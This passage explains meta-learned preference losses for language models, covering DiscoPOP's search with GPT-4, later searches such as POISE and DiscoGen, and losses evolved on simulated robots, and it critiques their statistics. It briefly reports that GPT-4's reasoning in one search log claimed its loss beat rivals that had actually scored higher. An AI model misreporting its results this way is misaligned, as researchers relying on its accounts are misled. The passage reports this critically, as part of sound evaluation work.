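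For unfamiliar requests, the choice depends mostly on whether the labeller can rank the answers correctly. The explicit reward models in Lin's study ranked only about two thirds of unfamiliar pairs correctly, and those pairs came from public datasets not very different from the training data. A developer could have people judge a few hundred of the policy's answers to the new kind of prompt and check how often the labeller's rankings match theirs. This requires some new human judgements, but far fewer than labelling the whole set.

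## Can a language model find a better loss by writing and testing code?

Researchers derived DPO, IPO, TPO and χPO from assumptions about how judges choose or how data can be misleading. They can also look for a loss by trial and error, training a model with each candidate and checking how good its answers are. A loss found this way is called a meta-learned objective. The losses in DPO's family take only a few lines of code, so a language model can write the candidates.

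### Two nested loops

The inner loop trains a policy with a candidate loss $f$. The outer loop scores the trained policy and uses the score to choose the next candidate. Together they try to solve

$$\max_{f}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\eta(\pi_K)\big] \quad \text{where} \quad \pi_K = \mathrm{Train}(f,\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}},\, \mathcal{D},\, K)$$

Here $\mathrm{Train}$ stands for $K$ steps of ordinary preference tuning on the pairs $\mathcal{D}$, starting from the reference model. The function $\eta$ measures answer quality, for example with a benchmark score. The expectation averages over the randomness in training and scoring.

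The argument for such a search is that it selects losses for the results developers want. DPO's derivation describes the best policy under the Bradley–Terry model, but training for two passes over 7,000 pairs may produce a policy far from that one. The outer loop scores the policy that training produces, including the effects of the network, the optimiser and the wrong labels. It also scores answers to prompts outside the training data. A loss that leads to over-optimisation or a runaway policy should therefore get a poor score, even if the policy fits the training pairs well.

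The argument against finding a loss by search is that the only evidence for the result is its performance on the tests used to select it, whereas a loss derived from theory comes with reasons to expect it to work beyond those tests.

### How the DiscoPOP search worked

Lu and colleagues ran the best-known search of this kind, using OpenAI's GPT-4 to write the losses. They prompted GPT-4 to act as a machine learning researcher and showed it the code and scores of four existing losses, including DPO (7.89 out of 10) and IPO (7.84). GPT-4 replied with a short line of reasoning, a name for its new loss, and the code. For each pair, the code took four inputs, the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers under the policy and under the reference model.

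Unit tests checked that GPT-4's code ran and returned output of the right shape. If the code failed, the team sent GPT-4 the error message and had it try again. If the code passed, the team used the new loss in place of DPO's to tune the gemma-7b SFT model on the 7,000 Argilla pairs, with $\beta$ fixed at 0.05 and all other settings unchanged. They then tested the tuned model on the 80 two-turn questions of MT-Bench, added its score to the conversation and asked GPT-4 for the next loss.

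Each training run took about 30 minutes on eight A100 GPUs, so training with the roughly 100 losses the team evaluated would have taken about 50 hours.

The scores seem to have guided the search, at least in a smaller trial on image classification. When the researchers hid the scores from GPT-4 in that trial, it found worse losses and made fewer improvements. But the reasoning it wrote beside its code was not always sound. In the published log of one preference search, GPT-4 wrote that its first proposal, which scored 7.71, had beaten the hinge loss (SLiC) and IPO, although they had scored higher, at 7.88 and 7.84.

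### The DiscoPOP loss

The loss that the team chose to promote, and named DiscoPOP (discovered preference optimisation), blends DPO's logistic loss with an exponential one:

$$f(\beta\rho) = \big(1 - \sigma(\beta\rho/\tau)\big)\, \log\big(1 + e^{-\beta\rho}\big) \;+\; \sigma(\beta\rho/\tau)\, e^{-\beta\rho}, \qquad \tau = 0.05$$

The logistic part dominates for pairs that the policy ranks wrongly, and the exponential part dominates for pairs that it ranks correctly. The table compares the two losses at three margins, with $\beta$ at 0.05. The "push" is how strongly a training step acts to raise the margin.

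| Margin $\rho$ | DPO loss | DiscoPOP loss | DPO push | DiscoPOP push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 1.313 | 1.313 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.847 | 0.50 | −0.78 |
| 20 | 0.313 | 0.368 | 0.27 | 0.37 |

The DiscoPOP and DPO losses are much alike except near a margin of zero, where minimising DiscoPOP reduces the margin instead of increasing it. DiscoPOP's value falls to 0.786 at a margin of −2.37, rises to 0.878 at 1.44, and then falls again. It rises because the exponential loss is higher than the logistic loss near zero (1 against 0.69), and the blend switches from logistic to exponential faster than either loss falls. DPO's loss is convex, which means that its slope never decreases as the margin grows, so it cannot have a dip followed by a bump.

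Every margin is zero when training starts, so the first step favours the rejected answers. Tang and colleagues had described a downward slope at zero as the main requirement for a loss in this family, but DiscoPOP slopes upward there. Lu and colleagues suggest that the upward-sloping region might add useful randomness or act as a kind of curriculum. A simpler explanation for why training still works is that the region is less than four units wide, while margins of 20 are not unusual at this $\beta$. Once a few updates have spread out the margins, most pairs probably lie outside the region and favour the chosen answers.

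The bump also looks like an accident. GPT-4's code calculated the blending weight from the raw margin $\rho$ without multiplying it by $\beta$. The team added $\tau$ afterwards so that the formula matched the code at $\beta = 0.05$ and kept its shape at other values of $\beta$. If the code had used $\beta\rho$ throughout, the loss would slope downwards at every margin, without a bump.

*DPO Unchained* (2025), a theoretical study of this family, argues that many published variants lie very close to DPO within the range of losses its theory allows. Its title also calls convexity dispensable, but that claim does not by itself justify a loss that rises, because a non-convex loss can still slope downwards everywhere.

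Lu's team also defended the dip by suggesting that it might trap pairs with doubtful labels. In a test on film reviews, 1.35% of training pairs ended up between the dip and the bump. The two answers in these pairs differed by an average of only 0.98 on a separate quality score, against 3.90 for all other pairs. The published breakdown gives 4.09 for pairs below the dip and 1.14 for pairs above the bump, but these two values must have been switched by mistake, because reversing them is the only way to reproduce the overall mean of 3.86. After this correction, pairs below the dip have nearly the same small difference (1.14) as pairs between the dip and the bump. So the policy tends to misrank close pairs, as one would expect, and there is little sign that the dip traps them in particular.

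### Results on tasks outside the search

The team tested seven of its best losses on tasks not used in the search. The table shows MT-Bench scores from the search and win rates (%) against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2 and against human summaries of Reddit posts. For the summarisation test, the team trained new models on about 8,000 summary pairs.

| Loss | MT-Bench (search) | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Summaries, raw |
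|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 7.888 | 11.23 | 12.81 | 88.27 |
| DPO, official model | 7.810 | 11.99 | 14.73 | not tested |
| DBAQL | 7.978 | 10.68 | 11.41 | 84.71 |
| AQL | 7.953 | 11.11 | 13.63 | 81.87 |
| PADLL | 7.941 | 14.07 | 14.89 | 88.54 |
| AQFL | 7.931 | 13.63 | 15.55 | 85.03 |
| CELL | 7.925 | 10.27 | 12.26 | 86.33 |
| DiscoPOP | 7.916 | 13.21 | 14.78 | 87.63 |
| PFL | 7.900 | 8.15 | 10.67 | 79.84 |

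DiscoPOP's headline result is a raw win rate of 13.21% (standard error 1.02), against 11.23% (0.97) for DPO. If the two errors are independent, the two-point gap is about 1.4 times its standard error, and a gap that large arises by chance fairly often. With length control, DiscoPOP leads the official DPO model by 0.05 points. Its best result is against the SFT starting model, where its length-controlled win rate was 65.2%, compared with 63.3% and 59.9% for the two DPO models. Those two DPO models differ by 3.4 points, which is more than DiscoPOP's 1.9-point lead over the better one.

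On summaries, DiscoPOP was slightly worse than DPO in three of the four comparisons that the team made.

The case for PADLL is arguably stronger than the case for DiscoPOP. PADLL is DPO's loss with half the weight on pairs that the policy currently ranks wrongly, which makes sense if many of those pairs are mislabelled. KLDPO does nearly the opposite, giving such pairs more weight. PADLL had the highest raw scores on both tasks, although its length-controlled score on summaries was well below DPO's (76.1% against 82.8%).

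The third task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using GPT-2, a much older and smaller OpenAI model. A classifier scored the reviews, and the team varied $\beta$. For values between 0.025 and 0.1, models trained with DiscoPOP earned higher rewards than those trained with DPO and stayed closer to the reference model. At 0.01, the DiscoPOP model got stuck writing mostly negative reviews, and at 2.5 or 5 the loss spiked and training collapsed.

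The formula suggests why a low $\beta$ fails. The dip and the bump sit at fixed values of $\beta\rho$, about −0.12 and 0.07, so lowering $\beta$ to 0.01 moves them to margins of −12 and 7. Between those margins the loss pushes a pair's margin down, and it pushes the margin up only once the margin has passed 7. Lu and colleagues also suspect that training got stuck in the dip, and they note that the search used only $\beta = 0.05$.

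### How the outer loop overfits

DBAQL had the best score on MT-Bench, the benchmark used in the search, but it did worse than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and when its summaries were compared with human-written ones. Across the seven losses, the rank correlation between MT-Bench and raw AlpacaEval 2 scores is only 0.32. Without PFL, which came last on both, the correlation is −0.09, so MT-Bench scores did not predict how the other six losses ranked on AlpacaEval 2.

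Part of the problem is luck. MT-Bench produces 160 grades, two for each question, so DBAQL's lead of 0.09 over DPO amounts to about 14 extra points in total. The two DPO models, trained with the same recipe, differ by 0.08, which suggests a standard deviation of very roughly 0.055 between runs. If 20 of the 100 candidates were exactly as good as DPO, the highest-scoring of them would lead DPO by about 0.10 on average, by chance.

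DBAQL's code makes it even more likely that it came first by luck. The code computes a "moving quantile" that it never uses. It also blends a logistic and an exponential loss according to how much the margins in a batch vary, and once they differ by more than a few units, nearly all the weight is on the logistic part. From then on, DBAQL is almost the same as DPO with $\beta$ at 0.056 instead of 0.05. It is hard to see why such a small change would put DBAQL first out of 100, or then make it do nine points worse than DPO in the length-controlled comparison with the SFT model. Perhaps the early steps matter a lot, or perhaps single runs vary even more than the difference between the two DPO models suggests.

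The other part is specialisation: a loss may really be better for this model, these 7,000 pairs, this $\beta$ and these 80 questions, but not in other settings. More runs of the same setup would not reveal this, though they would expose a loss that had won by luck.

DiscoPOP's own held-out scores are also not fully independent, because the team singled it out partly for doing well on those tasks. It had ranked sixth of the seven losses in the search. A fresh test would settle the matter, but independent tests of DiscoPOP are hard to find. Retraining all seven losses five times each would have taken about 18 hours on the same machines, roughly a third of the time the search took.

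Ranking accuracy on held-out pairs would not have been a good alternative for scoring candidate losses. Lu's team plotted this accuracy for four losses, and DiscoPOP had the lowest despite its good chat scores.

The search also barely explored its most interesting option, a loss like χPO that depends on how far each answer's own probability has moved. GPT-4 could have written one because the code received all four log-probabilities. Six of the seven listed losses use only the margins, so they assign the same loss to the steady policy and the runaway one in the earlier example with answers A, B and C. The exception, PFL, checks whether the policy itself gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one. It did worst, but its code left out $\beta$, so this was not a fair test of the idea.

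### Later searches

Language models have become far better at programming since GPT-4, and later searches give them more information. Most of these searches no longer target offline preference losses. In *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for improvements to GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. Their system, POISE, uses Google's Gemini 3 Pro to propose an algorithm, implement it, check that the code matches the proposal, and analyse the training run. POISE archives all of this for use in later proposals.

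POISE tested 63 variants on a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model. The best variant raised a weighted average over six benchmarks from 47.8 to 52.5. The largest gain was on AIME 2025, a competition with 30 problems, where the share solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 26.7% to 43.3%. The five additional problems solved account for about 70% of the overall gain. The same weighted average guided the search, so the best variant's score has the same upward bias as DBAQL's. Xia and colleagues say that transfer to open-ended dialogue has not yet been shown.

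The paper attributes much of the gain to "analytic-variance scaling", which changes the divisor GRPO applies to the difference between each answer's reward and its group's average. But in the published formulas, the new divisor is the same standard deviation that GRPO already uses, apart from the safeguard against dividing by zero. The language model's explanation of the scaling may be plausible, but it isn't evidence that the scaling works. The variant also had a stricter format penalty and a lower entropy setting, and the appendix warns that the gain reflects all these changes together.

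POISE's results suggest that a search should keep more than the current leaders. In 11 of 21 rounds, the best later algorithm did not descend from the highest-scoring parent. The overall winner came from a variant that scored 44.2, below plain GRPO, so keeping only the leaders would have lost it.

*AutoPref* (2026) uses a language model to search for preference losses, but for networks that solve combinatorial problems such as route planning, where a program can compute which of two solutions is better. It reduces computation by screening each candidate's behaviour before training and keeping training runs short. *RLDISCOVER* (2026), which evolves learning rules for three standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, concentrates training on the most promising candidates. It reports that similar mechanisms turned up in independent searches, which is better evidence against luck than one high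 score, and that some of them transferred to other tasks.

*Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct study of outer-loop overfitting. Its tool, DiscoGen, generates tasks in which a language model that can run code has to improve part of a learning algorithm. The model can experiment on some datasets, while others stay hidden until it has finished. Three open models from 2025 scored below the standard algorithms they were meant to improve. The standard algorithms were rated 1129 on the visible datasets and 1144 on the hidden ones, while the rating of the best model, DeepSeek-V3.2, fell from 1031 to 998. Goldie and colleagues read the relative gain of the standard algorithms as a sign of overfitting. Stronger models may do better, and DiscoGen has no tasks on preference tuning.

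The same study points to a remedy, which is to tune the instructions on more tasks. The researchers had another language model revise DeepSeek's instructions 30 times, using either a single task or 30 different ones. With 30 tasks, the rating on hidden datasets was 1067, compared with 965 for one task. In fields of machine learning not used in the tuning, it was 1024 compared with 983. Scores on the visible datasets showed no such steady improvement. For preference losses, this suggests scoring each candidate on several models and datasets, which multiplies the compute needed for every step in the outer loop.

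The compute needed for each trial also limits what kind of search is possible. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) finds that having a language model propose algorithms needs few trials and gives readable results. The readable code lets us see that DiscoPOP's bump comes from a missing $\beta$. The main alternative is to train a neural network to act as part of the algorithm. This is slow and almost impossible to interpret, but according to the same comparison it scales best to long training runs and many inputs. It also needs far more trials than is practical when each takes 30 minutes on eight processors. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) avoids this problem by searching on a separate task that needs less compute, then transferring the result to language models.

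## Can a loss evolved in a robot simulator improve language models?

In *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (NeurIPS 2025), a team at Oxford evolved preference losses on simulated robots and then tried to apply what they had learned to language models. Simulated robots learn much faster than language models, and the simulator measures their performance exactly, so evaluating them doesn't require a judge that might favour long answers.

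*Learning Loss Landscapes in Preference Optimization* (Alfano, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) was the first version of this work. The tests on language models changed between versions, which matters when judging how well the results transfer.

The robot experiments have the same structure as preference tuning. A starting position takes the place of the prompt, and a trajectory (the series of movements that follows) takes the place of the answer. The policy assigns each movement a probability, and a preference pair contains two trajectories from the same starting position.

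### A wider choice of penalty

DPO's derivation starts from a problem that rewards good answers and penalises KL divergence from the reference model. Alfano and colleagues replace the KL divergence with any member of a larger family, the Bregman divergences. Each one comes from a bowl-shaped (strictly convex) function $h$, called a mirror map:

$$D_h(p, q) = h(p) - h(q) - \nabla h(q) \cdot (p - q)$$

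The divergence is the height of the gap at $p$ between the bowl and its tangent at $q$. The bowl lies above the tangent because it curves upwards. Where it curves more sharply, a move of the same size gives a larger divergence.

The team uses mirror maps that treat every answer's probability the same way. An increasing function of a single probability, written $\phi^{-1}$, gives the map's slope and so describes the whole map. If $\phi^{-1}(p) = \log p$, the divergence is the KL divergence. If $\phi^{-1}(p) = 2p$, it is the squared distance between the two sets of probabilities.

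These two penalties differ greatly for rare answers. Suppose one answer's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.1 and another's from 0.5 to 0.599. Both gain 0.099, so each adds about 0.0098 to the squared distance. The first change adds about 39 times as much to the KL divergence as the second.

χPO also changes the penalty, but it belongs to another family, in which the penalty depends on the ratio between the two policies' probabilities. The KL divergence is the only member of both families.

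### From the penalty to a loss

The derivation follows the same route as DPO's. At the best policy $\pi^*$, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the objective. Each answer's reward, minus the extra penalty for making it slightly more likely, must therefore equal the same constant $\lambda(x)$ for all answers to a prompt:

$$r(x,y) - \beta\big[\phi^{-1}(\pi^*(y \mid x)) - \phi^{-1}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x))\big] = \lambda(x)$$

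This gives the reward in terms of the policy. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, so $\lambda(x)$ cancels, just as $\beta \log Z(x)$ does in DPO. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the policy in training gives the loss for Mirror Preference Optimisation (MPO):

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[\phi^{-1}(\pi_\theta(y_w)) - \phi^{-1}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)) - \phi^{-1}(\pi_\theta(y_l)) + \phi^{-1}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l))\big]\Big)\Big]$$

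The formula leaves out the prompt $x$ to save space. When $\phi^{-1}$ is the logarithm, the expression in square brackets is the margin $\rho$ and the loss is the DPO loss.

The proof requires $\phi^{-1}$ to fall without limit as a probability approaches zero. This ensures that the best policy gives every answer a probability above zero, which the equation above requires. Squared distance doesn't meet this condition, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

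A second version of MPO does without the reference model. It treats every answer as equally likely to begin with, which makes the two reference terms cancel, and adds an SFT term to hold the policy near the data. Training then maximises

$$\psi(\pi_\theta(y_w)) + \lambda\, g\big(\phi^{-1}(\pi_\theta(y_w)) - \phi^{-1}(\pi_\theta(y_l))\big)$$

where $\psi$ is an increasing function that rewards imitation of the chosen answer, $\lambda$ is now a fixed weight, and the outer function $g$ turns the lead of the chosen answer into a score. The team calls this the one-step class, because SFT and preference tuning happen together. The version with a reference model is the two-step class.

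| Method | Class | $\psi(p)$ | $\phi^{-1}(p)$ | $g(\Delta)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Two-step | None | $\log p$ | $\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$ |
| ORPO | One-step | $\log p$ | $\log p - \log(1-p)$ | $\log\sigma(\Delta)$ |
| CPO | One-step | $\log p$ | $\log p$ | $\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$ |
| SLiC | One-step | $\log p$ | $\log p$ | $-\max(0,\, \delta - \Delta)$ |

CPO (contrastive preference optimisation) is close to ORPO but uses log-probabilities instead of log odds. The search for DiscoPOP kept the logarithm as the inner function and varied only the outer one, so the two searches could be combined.

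Losses in the one-step class take different values for the steady and runaway policies from the earlier example with answers A, B and C. The steady policy gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.72 and the runaway policy gives it 0.09, so the SFT part of the loss is 0.33 for the first and 2.41 for the second. The lead of A over B in ORPO's log odds is also larger for the steady policy, at 3.39 against 2.28. This second difference between the policies nearly disappears when the probabilities are those of whole long answers, because $\log(1-p)$ is then almost zero.

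### Evolving the functions

Small neural networks represent the unknown functions. In the first paper's version, each network has one layer of 126 units, divided among nine simple activation functions such as a square root, a cube, a logarithm and an exponential. The weights are non-negative and the activation functions are increasing, so the network's output never falls as the probability rises. The team also adds a logarithm and a log-odds term to the outputs so that the search can always return to ORPO. A network can take a second input that depends on how far training has progressed, which lets the loss change during the run.

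The search uses evolution strategies, a way of improving parameters without calculating how the result depends on each one. It draws a random direction $\epsilon$, trains one agent with the loss's parameters $\zeta$ moved slightly in that direction and another with them moved the opposite way, and compares the rewards that the two agents earn. If $F(\zeta)$ is the average reward after training with parameters $\zeta$, and $s$ is the size of the move, the estimated direction of improvement is

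$$\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\Big[\frac{\epsilon}{2s}\big(\hat F(\zeta + s\epsilon) - \hat F(\zeta - s\epsilon)\big)\Big]$$

Evolving the loss requires only the agent's final reward. The alternative, differentiating through the whole of training, would take too much memory in the main experiment because it would mean storing thousands of updates for each agent.

Each step of the search trains 256 agents and scores each on 100 trajectories. The main search ran for 256 steps, or 65,536 training runs, on a machine with four processors. Lu and colleagues needed half an hour to tune gemma-7b once. At that rate, the same number of runs would take nearly four years.

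The agents learn offline from a fixed set of pairs, but the outer loop, which searches for the loss, scored more than six million trajectories with the true reward. Developers have no such reward for open-ended requests, so the search only makes sense if the loss it finds is useful outside the simulator.

### An ant that must stop using a leg

The main test uses Ant, a four-legged robot in the MuJoCo physics simulator. The agent can already walk forwards and has to learn to do so without one of its legs. Alfano and colleagues chose this task because it resembles preference tuning, where a capable model has to adopt a new style without losing its skills.

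One version of the environment penalises use of the fourth leg. The starting agent, which walks on all four, earns 1,700 there, and a target agent trained directly in that environment earns 3,900. The researchers collected 1,000-step trajectories from both agents and arranged them in 1,280 pairs. A simulated judge picked the better trajectory in each pair according to the Bradley–Terry model.

The experiments used three kinds of dataset. In the clean one, every pair compares a trajectory from the target agent with one from the starting agent. The noisy datasets are the same except that each label has a 10%, 20% or 30% chance of being reversed. In the mixed-quality dataset, either agent may have produced either trajectory, so about a quarter of the pairs compare two good walks and another quarter compare two bad ones.

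The table gives the average reward of 25 trained agents. Standard errors are mostly below 100 for SFT, DPO and CPO, but reach several hundred for SimPO and for the loss evolved on mixed data.

| Loss | Clean | Mixed quality | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3287 | 2344 | 2733 | 2345 | 2049 |
| DPO | 3528 | 2766 | 3082 | 2530 | 1519 |
| CPO | 3450 | 2322 | 2967 | 2427 | 2000 |
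| SimPO | 3683 | 3117 | 2314 | 118 | −3828 |
| Evolved at 10% wrong, logistic $g$ | 3789 | 3210 | 3813 | 3280 | 3279 |
| Evolved on mixed data, learned $g$ | 3560 | 3627 | 3371 | 3230 | 2681 |
| Evolved at 30% wrong, learned $g$ | 3931 | 3244 | 3834 | 3735 | 3417 |

SimPO did very well on clean and mixed data, but with 30% of the labels wrong its agents scored −3,828, far lower than if they had never been trained. A wrong label makes SimPO lower the probability of a good trajectory, and it has no SFT stage or SFT term to keep the policy near movements that either agent would make. Agents trained with the best evolved loss on data with the same share of wrong labels scored 3,417.

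Wrong labels hurt SFT less because, at worst, they give it a bad example to imitate. Imitation hurts it on mixed data, though. When both walks in a pair are bad, the chosen one still uses all four legs, and SFT copies it. About a quarter of its examples therefore teach the wrong gait, and it scores about the same as when a fifth of the labels are wrong. Methods that learn from the difference between the two walks are affected less, because two bad walks differ little in gait.

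The comparison with hand-designed losses is partly fair, because the researchers tuned those losses separately for each dataset, while each evolved loss kept the same settings throughout. But the evolved losses came from a search on this same task, so their scores on the dataset used for the search probably overstate their performance. Scores on the other datasets are a better test, though they involve the same robot.

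The agents for a second robot, Hopper, started from random weights and learned from 5,120 pairs produced by a good agent, which scored 2,100, and a poor one, which scored 900. DPO scored only 693 with 10% of labels wrong and 458 on mixed data, both below the poor agent's score. SimPO scored 1,794 with 10% of labels wrong, so its weakness with wrong labels depends on the task and perhaps on the error rate.

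### What did evolution change?

The mirror map, the framework's new idea, contributed little. With a logistic outer function, the search in the two-step class returned to DPO, so it found no Bregman divergence better than the KL divergence. The resulting losses also scored almost the same as DPO. A version of DPO that uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence did about as well, scoring 3,621 on clean data and 1,633 with 30% of labels wrong.

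In the one-step class with a logistic outer function, evolution found a loss close to CPO but with different weights on its two terms. With 30% of labels wrong, CPO scored 2,000, the reweighted version 3,279, and the best loss with a learned outer function 3,417. Anyone who could tune the balance between SFT and preference training against the true reward could therefore have got about 90% of the improvement over CPO without a new kind of loss.

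The paper reports a low weight on the SFT term for noisy data and a high one for mixed data, yet cites this as confirmation that an SFT term protects against noise. The scores suggest that the two weights were swapped. The logistic loss evolved on mixed data behaved like SimPO, and its score fell to −3,967 when 30% of the labels were wrong.

On mixed data, learning the outer function raised the score from 3,153 to 3,627, but it also brought a risk of specialisation. A loss with a learned outer function, evolved on data with 10% of labels wrong, scored 3,724 on that dataset but only 1,771 when 30% were wrong. The logistic loss evolved on the same data still scored 3,279.

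Simplified formulas show what the learned outer functions do. Let $\Delta = \log \pi_\theta(y_w) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l)$ be the chosen trajectory's lead in log-probability. Both losses give the SFT term a weight of 0.82. For mixed data, the preference part, to be maximised, is

$$1.7\Delta + 0.33\Delta^2 + 0.36\Delta^3$$

For data with 30% of labels wrong, it is

$$\max(1.39\Delta^2,\; 0.12\Delta)$$

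As printed, the second formula would push a negative $\Delta$ further down, which contradicts the paper's account. The squared term was probably meant to count only when $\Delta$ is positive, like one of the shapes in the networks. The table is based on that assumption and shows how strongly each loss pushes the lead upwards.

| Lead $\Delta$ | Logistic, $\beta = 1$ | Evolved on mixed data | Evolved at 30% wrong |
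|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 4.70 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 3.44 | 2.78 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 13.40 | 8.34 |

The logistic loss gives the most weight to pairs that the policy ranks against the label. The loss evolved for noisy data trains on those pairs only through its SFT term, and gives increasing weight to pairs the policy already ranks correctly. This makes sense when many labels are wrong, because once the policy has learned the general pattern, a pair that contradicts it is quite likely to be mislabelled. PADLL, from the DiscoPOP search, is a milder version of the same idea.

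### Keep pushing after the pair is right

Alfano and colleagues concluded from these shapes that training should keep widening the gap in likelihood between the chosen and rejected trajectories even after the chosen one becomes more likely. Most hand-designed losses flatten out at that point.

Two further comparisons support this. RRHF, an older method similar to SLiC, stops raising the chosen trajectory relative to the rejected one as soon as it is ahead, whereas SLiC continues until the lead reaches a set size. SLiC did better on every dataset. The researchers then removed SLiC's limit, leaving a loss that adds the weighted log-probability of the chosen trajectory and subtracts that of the rejected one. It scored 3,774 on clean data and 3,617 with 10% of labels wrong, more than any established method they tested.

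But it scored only 1,569 with 30% of the labels wrong, less than SFT, and on mixed data it did worse than SimPO and IPO. Continuing to push on pairs helps when most of the labels are right. With worse labels, the loss also needs a way to avoid pushing on mislabelled pairs, which the evolved loss has.

The lesson also conflicts with much of the work on language models, including the finite margins that IPO and TPO aim for and the over-optimisation that Rafailov and colleagues found. A growing margin may do the ant little harm because all its data comes from two ways of walking, so making one less likely mostly makes the other more likely. In a language model, making one answer less likely can instead make unjudged answers more likely.

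### From the ant to gemma-7b

The team's tests on language models had three stages. In the first version of the paper, the team applied evolved losses directly to a language model trained on mixed-quality data and reported that these losses did better than ORPO. The losses kept the logistic outer function.

In a later version, the researchers used the lesson from the ant to design a loss by hand. CoLPO (constrained linear preference optimisation) keeps widening the lead past zero, up to a limit of 5, but only while the chosen answer's log-probability stays above a threshold. The threshold is meant to stop the model from widening the lead by making both answers less likely. The researchers trained gemma-7b on the 7,000-pair Argilla mix and used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to compare gemma's AlpacaEval answers with GPT-4's.

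| Loss | Win rate, raw (%) | Win rate, length-controlled (%) | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLiC | 16.8 | 13.2 | 3,016 |
| ORPO | 24.5 | 19.3 | 1,679 |
| CPO | 26.0 | 21.1 | 1,623 |
| CoLPO | 31.9 | 24.0 | 2,391 |

CoLPO scored highest, but its answers were almost 50% longer than CPO's, and controlling for length cut its lead from 6.0 points to 2.9. All four methods used the same learning rate and the same $\beta$, which may not suit them equally. The table also leaves out DPO and SimPO.

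By the end of training with CoLPO, the chosen answers had an average log-probability of −1.17 and the rejected ones −11.38, compared with −0.61 and −2.98 for ORPO. These must be averages per token, since whole answers are far less likely than that. CoLPO therefore made the chosen answers less likely than ORPO did, though its threshold of −1 seems to have stopped their probability from falling further.

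The latest version replaces CoLPO with another hand-designed loss, TA-MPO (called TeMPO in one version). It starts with SFT and gradually shifts to preference training, whereas the usual sequence switches from SFT to DPO all at once. The idea goes back to the first version of the paper, where losses that could change during training did much better in some settings, especially on data of mixed quality. A gradual shift is also consistent with the loss evolved for noisy data, in which the preference term has no effect on a pair until imitation has put the chosen trajectory ahead of the rejected one.

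The researchers tested TA-MPO on gemma-7b and mistral-7b with datasets of 7,000 pairs, in three combinations of model and data. With its best schedule, TA-MPO had the highest raw win rate in all three. It won 35.4% of comparisons in one setting, against 32.5% for the next best method, and 39.4% against 37.9% in another. Each figure has a standard error of 1.7 points. If the errors are independent, the leads are about 1.2 and 0.6 times their standard errors, so either could easily be due to chance.

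Other details weaken the case. DPO won one of the length-controlled comparisons. SimPO reached 33.6% when the team raised its target margin, which narrows the gap and suggests that some of the rival methods needed more tuning. TA-MPO's figures come from its best schedule, so they have the same upward bias as the scores of the losses that GPT-4 wrote. The abstract's claim that the new method "significantly" outperforms existing ones is too strong for two of the three settings.

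### The evolved losses did not transfer

The most informative result is that the evolved losses with a learned outer function, which had done best on the simulated ant, performed poorly when Alfano and colleagues used them on language models. A new loss, which people wrote using a lesson they had drawn from the evolved ones, did work on language models.

The researchers suspect that coverage explains the difference. The ant's data covers the relevant movements fairly well, while 7,000 pairs cover almost none of what a language model could write. A loss that evolved where coverage was good has never been tested against drift into unjudged answers, so the outer loop put no selection pressure on protecting against it.

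Scale may be another cause. Evolution shaped the outer function only over the leads that occurred while ants were training, and nothing constrains it beyond that range. In the formula for mixed data, a lead of 20 gives a push of about 447, roughly 130 times the push from a lead of 1. Leads of that size are common for whole answers of a few hundred tokens. If the language model's leads were that large, a few pairs that it already ranked correctly would dominate each update. Averaging log-probabilities over tokens would change the scale again. Rescaling the inputs would be an easy way to test this explanation, but the coverage explanation would be harder to check.

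The failure also raises doubts about using the ant to predict which hand-designed losses will work on language, and the paper's own tests give mixed evidence. On gemma-7b the methods ranked CPO, ORPO, SLiC, the same order as on the ant with 10% of labels wrong. However, the orders of three methods would match by chance one time in six, and the order on mixed data was different.

For other methods, the simulator results match the language results less closely. KTO's agents never earned a reward above 1,551 on the ant, less than the starting agent, although Karouzos and colleagues found KTO usable for summaries. SimPO's agents were nearly useless when a fifth of the labels were wrong. Yet developers use SimPO on chat data that may contain as many errors, and it was among the stronger methods compared with TA-MPO.

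One reason could be the type of error, since random reversals affect the clearest pairs as often as the closest ones, whereas human judges mostly disagree about close calls. The team tried a judge that made more mistakes on close pairs and saw no significant difference on the ant. However, all the ant's clean pairs are fairly clear, because they compare an agent that scores 3,900 with one that scores 1,700.

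### Evolved and random mirror maps in reasoning training

In *Beyond KL Divergence*, Yuan, Khandoga and Sankarapu (2026) applied the mirror map itself to language models, though for reinforcement learning instead of preference pairs. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that corrects two biases in how it weights answers. They replaced its KL penalty with other Bregman divergences and changed nothing else. A program checked each answer, so no judge was involved.

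Unlike the ant experiments, their study compared the evolved mirror map with one that had random parameters. Each map had 380 parameters, and the search ran for 15 steps with 12 candidates per step, or 180 training runs. They ran separate searches for school mathematics (GSM8K) and short Python problems (MBPP), then tested the MBPP-trained models on HumanEval, a different set of programming problems. The scores are percentages of problems solved, averaged over three runs.

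| Penalty | GSM8K | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 77.7 | 58.3 | 53.5 |
| KL divergence | 81.2 | 59.8 | 62.1 |
| Squared distance | 86.7 | 60.2 | 62.1 |
| Random mirror map | 85.1 | 60.1 | 59.5 |
| Evolved mirror map | 85.5 | 60.8 | 60.7 |

The evolved map beat the random one by 0.4 points on GSM8K (about five problems) and 0.7 points on MBPP (three or four problems). It also came out ahead when Yuan and colleagues repeated the experiment with GSPO, a related algorithm, so the small advantage may be real. But they conclude that a random map is good enough for most purposes. On GSM8K, the squared distance, which needs no search, beat both.

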